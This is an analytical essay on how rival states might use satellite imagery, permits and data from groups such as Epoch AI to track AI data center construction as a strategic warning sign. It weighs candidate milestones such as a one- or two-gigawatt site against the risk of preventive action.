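# AI data center construction, seen from satellites, as a warning sign for rival states

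## Why rivals look for a physical sign of AI progress

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centers. The largest AI data centers draw as much electricity as a city, cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, and commercial satellites can photograph them from the day crews clear the land. The computers inside limit the size of the AI models a country's developers can train. A government worried about a rival's progress in AI can therefore watch the rival's building sites for hints of future advances.

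Rivals worry that AI progress could shift the balance of power between states. Several American companies say publicly that they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some strategists think the first country to have such systems could permanently dominate the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear, which requires a set of difficult technical conditions to hold at once. But they argue that if rivals merely perceive American AI development as a threat to their survival, the risk of extreme action against the United States may rise.

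That action would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A state acts pre-emptively when it strikes because it believes an enemy is about to attack. It acts preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects a rival to grow so strong that fighting later would be worse than fighting now. Sabotaging or bombing a half-built data center, or threatening to, would be preventive.

Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to preventive war before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, strikes might not end a rival's program, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war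 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of estimates, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### The missing trigger

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI and is willing in principle to act must still decide when. In pre-emption, the enemy's preparations determine the timing. Prevention has no such trigger, and AI makes the timing even harder to choose, because developers release somewhat better models every few months and no single release separates a safe world from a dangerous one. Nuclear weapons marked a sharper break. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, thought it likely that the bombing of Hiroshima immediately transformed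 Japan's estimate of American capabilities. Nobody can name the AI event that would have the same effect, or be sure that there will be one.

AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and existing assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments looking at the same models may therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that no one knows where states' red lines on AI lie, even though it argues that a lead of several months could confer a large enough advantage to provoke strikes on AI infrastructure.

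A worried government can always find it reasonable to wait for one more step, because each step in a rival's progress is too small to justify a war. If it reasons this way every time, it will never act, or will act too late. With no agreed sign to wait for, leaders in a panic could also make the opposite mistake and treat almost any news as their last chance to act. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish notice of a study by the American policy institute, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger remain unclear.

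Construction seems to offer rival states a clearer sign of AI progress. A building gets its roof on a particular day, or a row of cooling machines appears between one satellite photograph and the next. The state building the data center cannot easily undo these changes, and a minister who has never read a technical paper can see them in the pictures. A government could also decide beforehand which event would worry it, which is much harder with a model's test scores.

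Although each site reaches its construction stages on definite dates, the buildout as a whole is another smooth curve. According to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. People still have to choose where to set a threshold on that curve and argue that a given date matters.

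### Indicators, capability and intent

Much of the vocabulary intelligence services use for this problem comes from Grabo, who was an analyst from 1942 to 1980. From 1949 she specialized in strategic warning, the effort to foresee hostile action by other states. She wrote a classified handbook on the subject in the early 1970s, and a shorter public version later appeared as *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002).

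Grabo distinguishes indicators from indications, which people outside the trade tend to confuse. An indicator is a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take while preparing for hostilities; analysts list such steps and watch for them. An indication is information that a step on the list is actually happening. For AI, "the rival finishes the cooling plant at a site above a stated size" could be an indicator, and a photograph of the finished plant would be an indication. A warning indicator in this sense is an observable event that a government has agreed in advance to treat as evidence that a rival is approaching something dangerous. A list written in calm conditions gives people something to be held to, which matters because Grabo found that those who readily draw conclusions from a military buildup in wartime become reluctant to do so in peacetime and reach for implausible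 explanations.

She also distinguishes strategic warning, which can come weeks or months ahead and does not require that action be imminent, from tactical warning, which reaches a commander when the attacking force is already moving. Construction is a very early form of strategic warning. Among the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from one to 3.6 years.

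Grabo argues that national intelligence should judge what an enemy intends as well as what it can do, because political leaders want to know what will happen. An old military precept holds that intelligence should estimate only what an enemy can do, and she thinks this is sound for a field commander. In Korea in 1950, American and allied forces advanced toward the Chinese border without defenses against a Chinese attack because their leaders presumed that China did not intend to intervene, and the attack nearly destroyed them. Grabo also denies that capabilities are always easier to judge than intentions. American analysts in the 1950s considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces. During the Vietnam War, it was often clear that North Vietnam meant to push supplies south, but very hard to tell how much arrived.

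She writes that an extraordinary buildup of force is "often the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states do not normally pay for a large concentration of combat power without expecting to use it.

This reasoning applies only partly to data centers. Epoch AI puts their capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so a large site is good evidence that its owner intends to do a lot of computing. But a data center can make money by answering customers' questions, while an army massed on a border has few peaceful uses. Grabo's inference from buildup to hostile purpose, the part of the rule a frightened government would most want to use, is therefore weaker for data centers.

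Patell and Guest suggest that an adversary of the United States may doubt whether AI could ever yield a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Satellite pictures of data center construction can help with the second question but provide almost no evidence on the other two. American intentions can also change after the capability arrives, since governments change and so do the aims of the people in them. Patell and Guest treat this as a serious obstacle to reassurance, and a suspicious rival could take it as a reason to plan around capability alone.

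### Inside an AI data center

Electricity usually reaches a data center from the public grid through a substation, a yard of transformers that changes the voltage and distributes the power. Some sites also generate their own. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on gas turbines beside the data halls and connect to the grid later. Backup generators, mostly diesel, take over if the main supply fails. The plans for one of the sites in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them.

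Inside the data halls, the power goes to the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers pack them tightly into cabinets called racks so the chips can exchange data quickly. A standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

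Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and at this density fans cannot remove it. Liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. In one common design, chillers (refrigeration machines) then move the heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside evaporate some of that water to release the heat. Another design uses air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air across their own coils and consume far less water. Both designs need large machinery in the open air, which is the main reason Epoch AI thinks large sites are hard to hide.

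AI data centers have a recognizable layout when seen from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes very large main halls, often with pale, flat roofs, alongside long rows of box-shaped generators, banks of fans and a substation. A warehouse may be as big, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges. The pattern is only a guideline, because power may come from a plant many miles away, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be indoors.

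Construction follows a fairly regular order. Crews clear the site, lay out the halls and pour foundations, then put up the steel frame, the roof and the outer walls. Next they install cooling equipment and substations. Commissioning, the testing before normal operation, comes last. Large sites go through this sequence building by building, so one hall can be running while the ground next to it is still bare, and a data center may open in stages over two years.

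### Measuring size

A data center's size usually means its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), and can be given as either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the power that a site can supply to its computing equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Total facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI uses the ratio at peak load in its estimates, and its *Methodology* sets the default at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 1 GW of total facility power would thus have about 830 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.2 and about 710 MW at 1.4. News reports seldom specify whether they mean IT power or total facility power.

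Both figures are for capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that, according to Epoch AI, because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

Power does not translate directly into computing, since newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore convert a site's chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. Epoch AI takes the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that it believes most large training runs use, and divides a site's total speed by that:

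H100e = (number of chips × operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

A red line fixed in megawatts would permit more computing every year, because the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, the largest site's power grows to about 2.3 times its previous level in a year, and its computing capacity to about 3.3 times.

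### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the work relies on optical imagery, satellite pictures taken in reflected sunlight. The detail they show depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites take free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to show land clearing and the outlines of new buildings. At Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a Sentinel-2 image showed the perimeter of a new data center and the first disturbed earth on October 14, 2024, one day before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Identifying individual machines requires about 50 centimeters per pixel, the Federation of American Scientists finds, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or better. The cooling tower fans at a Google site in Omaha are 5.5 meters across, which is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but about 18 pixels wide at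 30 centimeters. The fan counts are used in models that estimate megawatts from cooling equipment. Sharp, recent pictures cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, cloud can block them, and none of them shows the inside of a finished building.

Thermal imagery records the heat that surfaces give off, so in principle it can distinguish a working site from a finished but empty one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones for this purpose, but a foreign government could hardly fly drones over a rival's territory. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects that warm roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution, but it leaves tests of both thermal and radar imagery to future research. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses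 and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. They would be better at showing that a structure has gone up than at showing what it is.

Documents provide some details that satellite pictures don't show. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can give the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name, though those plans can change. Company statements sometimes disclose power capacity or chip numbers, but companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but a picture from that month showed unfinished foundations.

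Data center construction could be easy for one rival to check and difficult for another. Epoch AI warns that permit publication varies widely around the world, and its own database consists mostly of American sites. A Chinese analyst studying the United States can read local permit files, while an American analyst studying a more closed country has to rely much more on satellite images.

To warn a government about a rival's data center construction, an analyst has to work out how much computing capacity it will provide, what the owner will use that capacity for, and how much more exists that nobody has seen. Satellite images help most with capacity. Purpose is harder to judge because the contracts that determine who uses a building are often secret. A count of known sites also leaves out any capacity in smaller or less conspicuous ones.

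## Choosing which construction event counts as a milestone

Someone has to decide which construction event counts as a warning before analysts examine satellite images. Large sites pass through roughly the same stages, and any of them could serve as the warning. Early stages give a rival state plenty of time to respond, but they commit the owner to very little. Late stages show much more commitment, but the computers may already be running by then.

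| Event | How a rival can see it | Usual time until the first chips run | How easily the owner can delay or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or land deal | Local records and company statements, where a country publishes them | Two years or more for a large site | Very easily |
| Land clearing | Free satellite images | About eight to 20 months | Easily |
| Substation or power plant | Sharp commercial images | Varies widely | Delays are common, and owners can remove gas turbines |
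| Roofed shell | Free images show the outline, commercial ones the details | About five months | The shell can stand empty |
| Cooling installed | Sharp commercial images | Weeks to a few months | With difficulty, because idle machinery is expensive |
| First operation | Moving fans, water vapor, heat | None | The owner can switch the site off, but outsiders may not notice |
| Full capacity | Repeated sharp images | None, since earlier halls are already running | Plans change often |

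### From permit to full capacity

Developers can seek permits years before a data center starts running. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at one to two years for a $3 billion data center, and at two to three years for a very large one or a power plant. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) reports that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. A developer facing that wait has good reason to start more projects than it will finish. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that proposals for sites above 100 MW kept growing at a record rate in the first half of 2026, and a proposal costs little. Epoch AI's own rankings leave out a planned site until construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. A government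 that used permits as its milestone would be alarmed by data centers that may never be built.

Land clearing is better evidence because someone has paid to start work. Low-resolution images of a site arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting, so Epoch AI can date the start of work fairly well. But an owner who stops at this stage loses little, since computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a large site's final cost. The time from clearing to computing also varies widely. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that crews began clearing land beside an existing building in Memphis on February 28, 2025. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (earlier called xAI), had its first cluster of chips running there by October 19, less than eight months later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that clearing at a site in Inner Mongolia, China, began in October 2023 and that the first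 hall started up about 20 months later, at only 42 MW.

Power equipment has no fixed place in the construction sequence. For Colossus 2, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines at the same time as the cooling machines. It put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Turbines can also be removed. The Federation of American Scientists reports that an aerial survey of the company's first Memphis site found 35 turbines where the permits allowed 15, and that the company began dismantling the extra ones after residents complained.

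A finished roof is easy to date and hard to dispute. Epoch AI assumes a data center will first operate 150 days after its roof is finished, and pushes that estimate back if cooling or power isn't in place by then. But the roof also hides the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists notes that while these are exposed, an analyst may be able to work out how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

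If the milestone is a threshold in megawatts, the installation of cooling equipment is the first event that lets outsiders judge from observation whether a site has reached it, because analysts estimate capacity by counting the cooling units. Before then, the figure comes from the owner's plans. However, waiting for cooling equipment leaves little warning before the data center starts running. By September 8, 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and the first cluster was running six weeks later.

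Full capacity is hard to use as the final milestone because owners keep revising their plans. Colossus 2 went from 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, and Epoch AI expects about 1,530 MW in early 2027. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

### Testing the gigawatt

A usable milestone would be a discrete event, so that nobody has to argue about whether it has happened. It would be rare, visible to both sides, and hard for the owner to fake. It would also be relevant to what AI systems the owner can build, and come early enough for a worried government to respond.

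The most obvious candidate is a single site reaching a gigawatt. Companies and journalists already talk in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's study of construction times uses a gigawatt as one of its three milestones, along with the start of work and first operation. Epoch AI's latest count covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total facility power. Two have passed a gigawatt of IT power: Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) and the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW). The next largest are OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW), Meta's Prometheus (676 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta (636 MW).

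Whether a site has reached one gigawatt depends on how its power is counted. At Epoch AI's two default overhead ratios, Abilene's 824 MW of IT power comes to either 989 MW or 1,154 MW of total facility power, which is just short of a gigawatt or well past it. Its IT power may never reach a gigawatt, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, gives 824 MW as the final planned size. The estimates are also rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have 750 MW or 1,350 MW. Two governments using different estimates could disagree for months about whether a site had reached the milestone.

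"The fourth building at this site starts up" is a much clearer milestone than "the site reaches a gigawatt", because a building is either running or not, and capacity is added in blocks of up to a few hundred megawatts. The building milestone would be harder to explain to a head of state, though.

Construction milestones have the advantage of being easy to observe, at least at American sites. Anyone can download Epoch AI's figures, so officials in Beijing and Washington can see the same number and know the other side can too. SpaceX's filing ahead of its share sale also gives the number of chips and the power for Colossus 2. Chinese sites are harder to follow, and Epoch AI says it may have missed a large facility outside the United States.

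One gigawatt is a milestone only weakly linked to capability. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if trends held. With the mix of chips at Colossus 2, that would take about 2.1 GW of IT power, so one gigawatt is less than the trend already implied. Nobody has shown that a model trained on a gigawatt can do something dangerous that one trained on 800 MW cannot. A site may also never be used for training. TechNode (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with DeepSeek's plans, the Chinese developer wants at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia and intends to use them to answer users' requests.

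The gigawatt milestone is the hardest to fake, because nobody is likely to spend billions of dollars on cooling equipment as a bluff. Staying below the threshold is easier. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, so two 600 MW sites 15 km apart would not count as reaching a gigawatt, even if fiber-optic cables let them work on the same model. So far, developers have linked separate campuses into one training cluster only at smaller scales.

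A site can run many AI chips long before it crosses the gigawatt threshold. New Carlisle had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s running in June 2025, about 16 months before Epoch AI logged it as passing a gigawatt of IT power. A state that wanted to act before the site could train anything would have to rely on forecasts, and the forecast dates have slipped. In November 2025 Epoch AI listed five sites likely to pass a gigawatt of total facility power during 2026. With the default overheads, its later figures imply that New Carlisle, forecast for January, passed around March, and Colossus 2, forecast for February, passed between April and June. Abilene, forecast for July, passed in about November if at all. The Microsoft and Meta sites, forecast for March and May, still hadn't passed. Some of this may reflect corrected estimates instead of late building, but a government that planned strikes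 around the forecasts would have had the wrong date for all five sites.

The best version of the gigawatt milestone is probably "cooling for a gigawatt is in place". Outsiders can photograph the cooling equipment, and it can be in place some weeks before the chips are running. The milestone would still be a rare event.

### A line that sites keep crossing

In September 2024, SpaceXAI's first Memphis site set a record with 100,000 H100e, and a cautious government might have made that size its threshold. In the June 2026 data behind Epoch AI's study of record-setting sites, about 25 sites had reached that threshold, including one in China. That is more than one crossing a month. Officials would have stopped paying attention to the threshold or raised it, and each crossing that brought no reaction would have given builders more reason to ignore the threshold.

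How long a new line would last depends on how fast the record grows. If the record multiplies by *g* each year, a threshold set at *k* times today's record lasts

*t* = log *k* / log *g* years.

With computing capacity doubling every seven months, *g* is about 3.3, and a line at ten times the current record would last about 23 months. But Epoch AI based its estimate on only ten record-setting observations. When it ran the calculation 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most values of *g* fell between 2.3 and 5.1, which means the line would last 17 to 33 months. An earlier study by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues covered more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found a slower doubling time of nine months. At that rate, the line would last about 30 months.

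The size of the largest site also grows in jumps. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth would return to trend with the opening of two very large sites, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and the other Meta's Hyperion. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from about 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million.

These pauses keep a well-placed threshold useful for longer. Among the largest planned sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, five should exceed 1.5 GW of IT power by 2028. Only one, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should pass 2 GW, reaching about 2.26 GW in the second quarter of that year. Two gigawatts is therefore a much better threshold than one gigawatt for marking a rare event, though crossing it would still become ordinary a few years later.

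### Lines measured against other sites

A relative threshold, such as "a site twice the size of the next largest", could avoid becoming outdated as data centers in general get larger. It also better matches rivals' fear of falling far behind.

According to Epoch AI's June 2026 data, only one site since mid-2024 has led the runner-up by enough to meet that test. In February 2025 SpaceXAI's first Memphis site reached 200,000 H100e, 2.5 times as much as Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska. Twelve days later a Microsoft site with 150,000 came online, cutting the lead to about 1.3 times. The dates can be wrong by three months for record holders and six for other sites, so the test might have been met for half a year or not at all. No leader since then has been much more than 1.5 times the size of the runner-up. Colossus 2 now has about 1.45 times as much computing capacity as Abilene, a lead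 smaller than the possible errors in the two estimates.

The runner-up is usually also an American site, so the comparison is useless to Beijing, which would care more about how American sites compare with its own. In mid-2026 Colossus 2 had more than eight times the computing capacity of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100e. A threshold of, say, five times the capacity of China's largest site would therefore have been no use as a warning, because the United States had already passed it.

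Share of world computing capacity is a more sensible measure. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales of AI chips through 2025 at 20.2 million H100e, of which New Carlisle, the record holder at the end of March 2026, had about 3.4 percent. But the world total has to come from sales figures, because satellites can't supply it. The known sites accounted for only 26 percent of the world's capacity in March 2026, and Epoch AI had raised its coverage to only 44 percent by September. A state would therefore be asking its rival to respect a threshold that neither could check in satellite images. A site's share can also rise without any new construction there, because a project elsewhere is late.

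A government could combine the two by watching for an absolute number and resetting it every year or so to keep pace with the world total. This would work adequately as a private rule for its own analysts, but it would be a poor signal to a rival, who would have to keep track of each change to the number.

### What a megawatt buys

Power is easier to estimate from outside than computing capacity, but a megawatt supports different amounts of computing at different sites. The last column shows how much computing capacity each site would have if it grew to one gigawatt of IT power with its present mix of chips.

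| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | Computing capacity at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | about 1.24 million H100e |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | about 1.18 million H100e |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | about 0.79 million H100e |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | about 0.48 million H100e |

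Most of the gap comes from the chips. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend processors, which do less work per watt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. A Chinese site using Ascend chips would need a gigawatt to match what Colossus 2 could do with about 400 MW. If both countries accepted a one-gigawatt limit, the American side would get roughly two and a half times as much computing out of it. If the American government applied its own gigawatt threshold to China, it would be reacting to a much smaller program than it imagined. There are also gaps between American sites. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses the company's own chips, has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

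Outsiders often have to guess which chips a data center contains, so setting the threshold in H100e would fix this only in theory. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the mix of chips it thought was installed there. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. If the threshold had been 75,000 H100e, that revision alone would have moved the site from above it to below it.

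### Can an arbitrary line work?

Some readers will think it misguided to choose a milestone at all. They will argue that construction, added up across a hundred sites, is as continuous as AI progress, and that 1,000 MW is not meaningfully different from 950. On this view, a state that says it will act at a gigawatt has picked a round number, and both its rival and its own ministers will notice that the choice is arbitrary.

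In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to write down any positive number and try to match what the others wrote, the most common answer was 1. People manage to coordinate on answers that stand out, even when there is no other reason to prefer them. Schelling called such answers focal points.

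He thought adversaries do the same. Enemies in a limited war can respect a river or a parallel of latitude without signing anything, because each expects the other to see it as the place to stop. He applied this to nuclear weapons too. Explosive power is also a continuum, and a small nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a very large conventional attack, but the line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held because everybody recognizes it and expects everybody else to. If that line can keep the peace, a critic can't dismiss a one-gigawatt milestone just because it is arbitrary.

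One gigawatt has some of what a focal point needs. It is a round number in a unit that engineers use the same way in every country, and people in the industry already treat reaching it as an achievement. But other thresholds are just as round and memorable, such as the 100,000 AI chips that one planned building at Horinger would reportedly hold. Two governments could also both settle on "a gigawatt" and mean events several months apart, if one counts IT power and the other counts total facility power.

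Schelling's examples rely on a shared interest that is harder to find here. In the New York puzzle both people want to meet, and in a limited war both sides want to avoid a larger one. A company building a data center gains nothing by stopping at 999 MW unless it believes something bad will happen at 1,000. So the line works only if the threat behind it is credible, and choosing a round number doesn't make it credible.

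The other condition is that people have kept to the line so far. Each year in which nobody uses a nuclear weapon strengthens the habit of not using them. The gigawatt line doesn't meet this condition, because two American sites have already passed it and more are close. A rival that declared it a red line now would be asking builders to go back below a level they passed without hearing any objection.

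The continuity objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. States do coordinate on arbitrary lines, and construction has enough visible steps to provide one. But focal points help two sides form the same expectation, and a government choosing a private trigger for its own analysts doesn't need that help. It needs a number that it has good reason to think marks a dangerous level of capability, and nobody has found that number yet.

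States that want a shared threshold should name it before anyone reaches it. Two gigawatts of IT power at one site is still an option, since no site has reached it and, if Epoch AI's projections hold, none will until 2028. But publishing the threshold would also show builders how to avoid it, by stopping at 1.9 GW and putting the next hall 15 km away.

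## Finding the sites and following them to start-up

Analysts can't judge whether a data center has crossed a threshold until they know where it is. No government publishes a complete list of AI data centers, and companies choose which locations to disclose, so several groups compile their own lists. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its list to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its list and method, so outsiders know the most about how Epoch AI searches.

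### From a news story to an address

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search by reading company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts, and by going back through the organization's older list of GPU clusters, which already contained OpenAI's site in Abilene. The data company Aterio reported another site, Goodnight, and a New York Times story led the team to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi.

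A lead like this often gives only a city or county, so the researchers scan the area by eye in free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2. A hall 300 meters long spans 30 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a new hall, or the bare earth cleared for one, stands out against farmland. In the Mississippi case, the team knew only that the buildings were in Madison County. They spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on buildings that could have been data centers, and found that the design matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Companies reuse their designs, so each confirmed site makes the owner's next one easier to recognize.

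If scanning the area turns up nothing, the researchers use AI tools to look for documents, and often find a permit with a precise address. They find other sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

The last step is to confirm the site in a high-resolution image. Epoch AI looks for cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation together, because any one of these alone is weak evidence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation beside a data hall may serve another facility. In China, the substation often sits inside a plain rectangular building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out of it. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, even though one of its data centers can house tens of thousands of chips.

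The procedure depends on having a lead, such as a news report or a public file. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from images alone, because they may look too much like other industrial buildings. It describes automatic detection as still mostly an idea, because it would require a very large set of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from factories. So a state that kept a project out of the news and public files would block the first step of the search, even if the finished building were visible from orbit.

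### How much the search has found

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. It made the estimate by comparing the capacity of the sites it knows about with a world total based on chip sales.

A year earlier the database covered 15 percent of the world's capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The world total was growing too, so the capacity in the database more than tripled in twelve months. Some of the increase was new construction, and some was older sites that the researchers hadn't found or measured before. A government that used the database total to track a rival would therefore overestimate how fast the rival was building. To avoid this, its analysts would have to record both when each site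 reached a given size and when they found out.

How much it matters that half of the world's capacity is missing depends on what a warning system is watching for. Epoch AI starts with the largest data centers and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore probably in older or smaller buildings, including the many sites below 100 MW that Epoch AI thinks could add up to a lot. This kind of coverage could support a warning tied to the size of a rival's largest site, because very large sites attract attention, but not one tied to a rival's total capacity.

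The 45 percent figure is also a global average. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its mostly American list, but coverage is probably still above 45 percent for the United States and below it for China. An official in Washington therefore can't work out from the global figure how much Chinese capacity is missing.

### What American filings reveal

Developers in the United States have to tell several authorities what they are building, and many of those authorities put the paperwork online. Air-quality permits are usually the most useful, because developers often buy enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak. A permit for 100 generators of 2.5 MW each would then indicate a site of about 250 MW. This method is becoming less reliable because, according to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup power than they would need at peak.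 Gas turbines also require an air permit, and the applications sometimes include blueprints.

Building permits, water permits and tax agreements also provide information about the sites. A developer that wants a tax break has to describe its project to the local government, and Epoch AI has used one such agreement to study the Goodnight site. Grid operators publish information because they have to plan for new demand. In 2024, MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported new loads that included many large data centers.

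The electricity supply for SpaceXAI's first Memphis site shows how analysts can check utility records and satellite images against each other. In July 2024 the city's utility published a Google Earth image marked with an 8 MW substation and the planned site of a 150 MW one. A satellite image from October 2025 shows a third substation, about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from its size that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's May 2025 announcement that it was building a substation to supply the company with another 150 MW. The inference would have been much less certain without the utility's figure for the second substation.

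Filings are less useful for dating events, because each document describes a single moment. Epoch AI notes that by the time its records show a site passing 1 gigawatt, the site may already have 1.2 or 1.5.

### Thinner records in China and the Gulf

Chinese authorities publish a lot about data centers, but mostly as regional totals. Officials in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, count 62 data center projects at various stages and about 150,000 petaflops of installed computing power, 146,000 of them for AI, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The total doesn't show what each site has, and it is hard to convert into an equivalent number of chips without knowing which number format the officials used. If they counted 8-bit operations, the AI share would equal about 74,000 H100s,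 less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus there alone. If they counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, it would equal about 148,000.

Documents about individual projects do exist. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings. It found that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai had approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. The plans called for about 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which the United States had restricted from sale to China since 2022.

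Unlike an American air permit, these filings named the chips. But a plan to install chips is weak evidence that anyone has them. American officials thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, and people who knew the black market doubted that any network could smuggle in over 100,000. Counting the chips in the filings would have overstated the restricted Nvidia hardware in China by a factor of four or more.

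Small disclosures can reveal a project. DeepSeek posted a job opening for a data center engineer in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, and analysts took it as a hint that the company planned to build there, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Foreigners can also visit sites in the region, as people sent by SemiAnalysis have done, and the firm's paid database covers over 1,000 Chinese facilities. Even so, analysts often have an incomplete picture. In Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, the estimates for a 221 MW campus are based on satellite images, the cooling equipment and the chips available in China, and ByteDance is only "possibly" the user.

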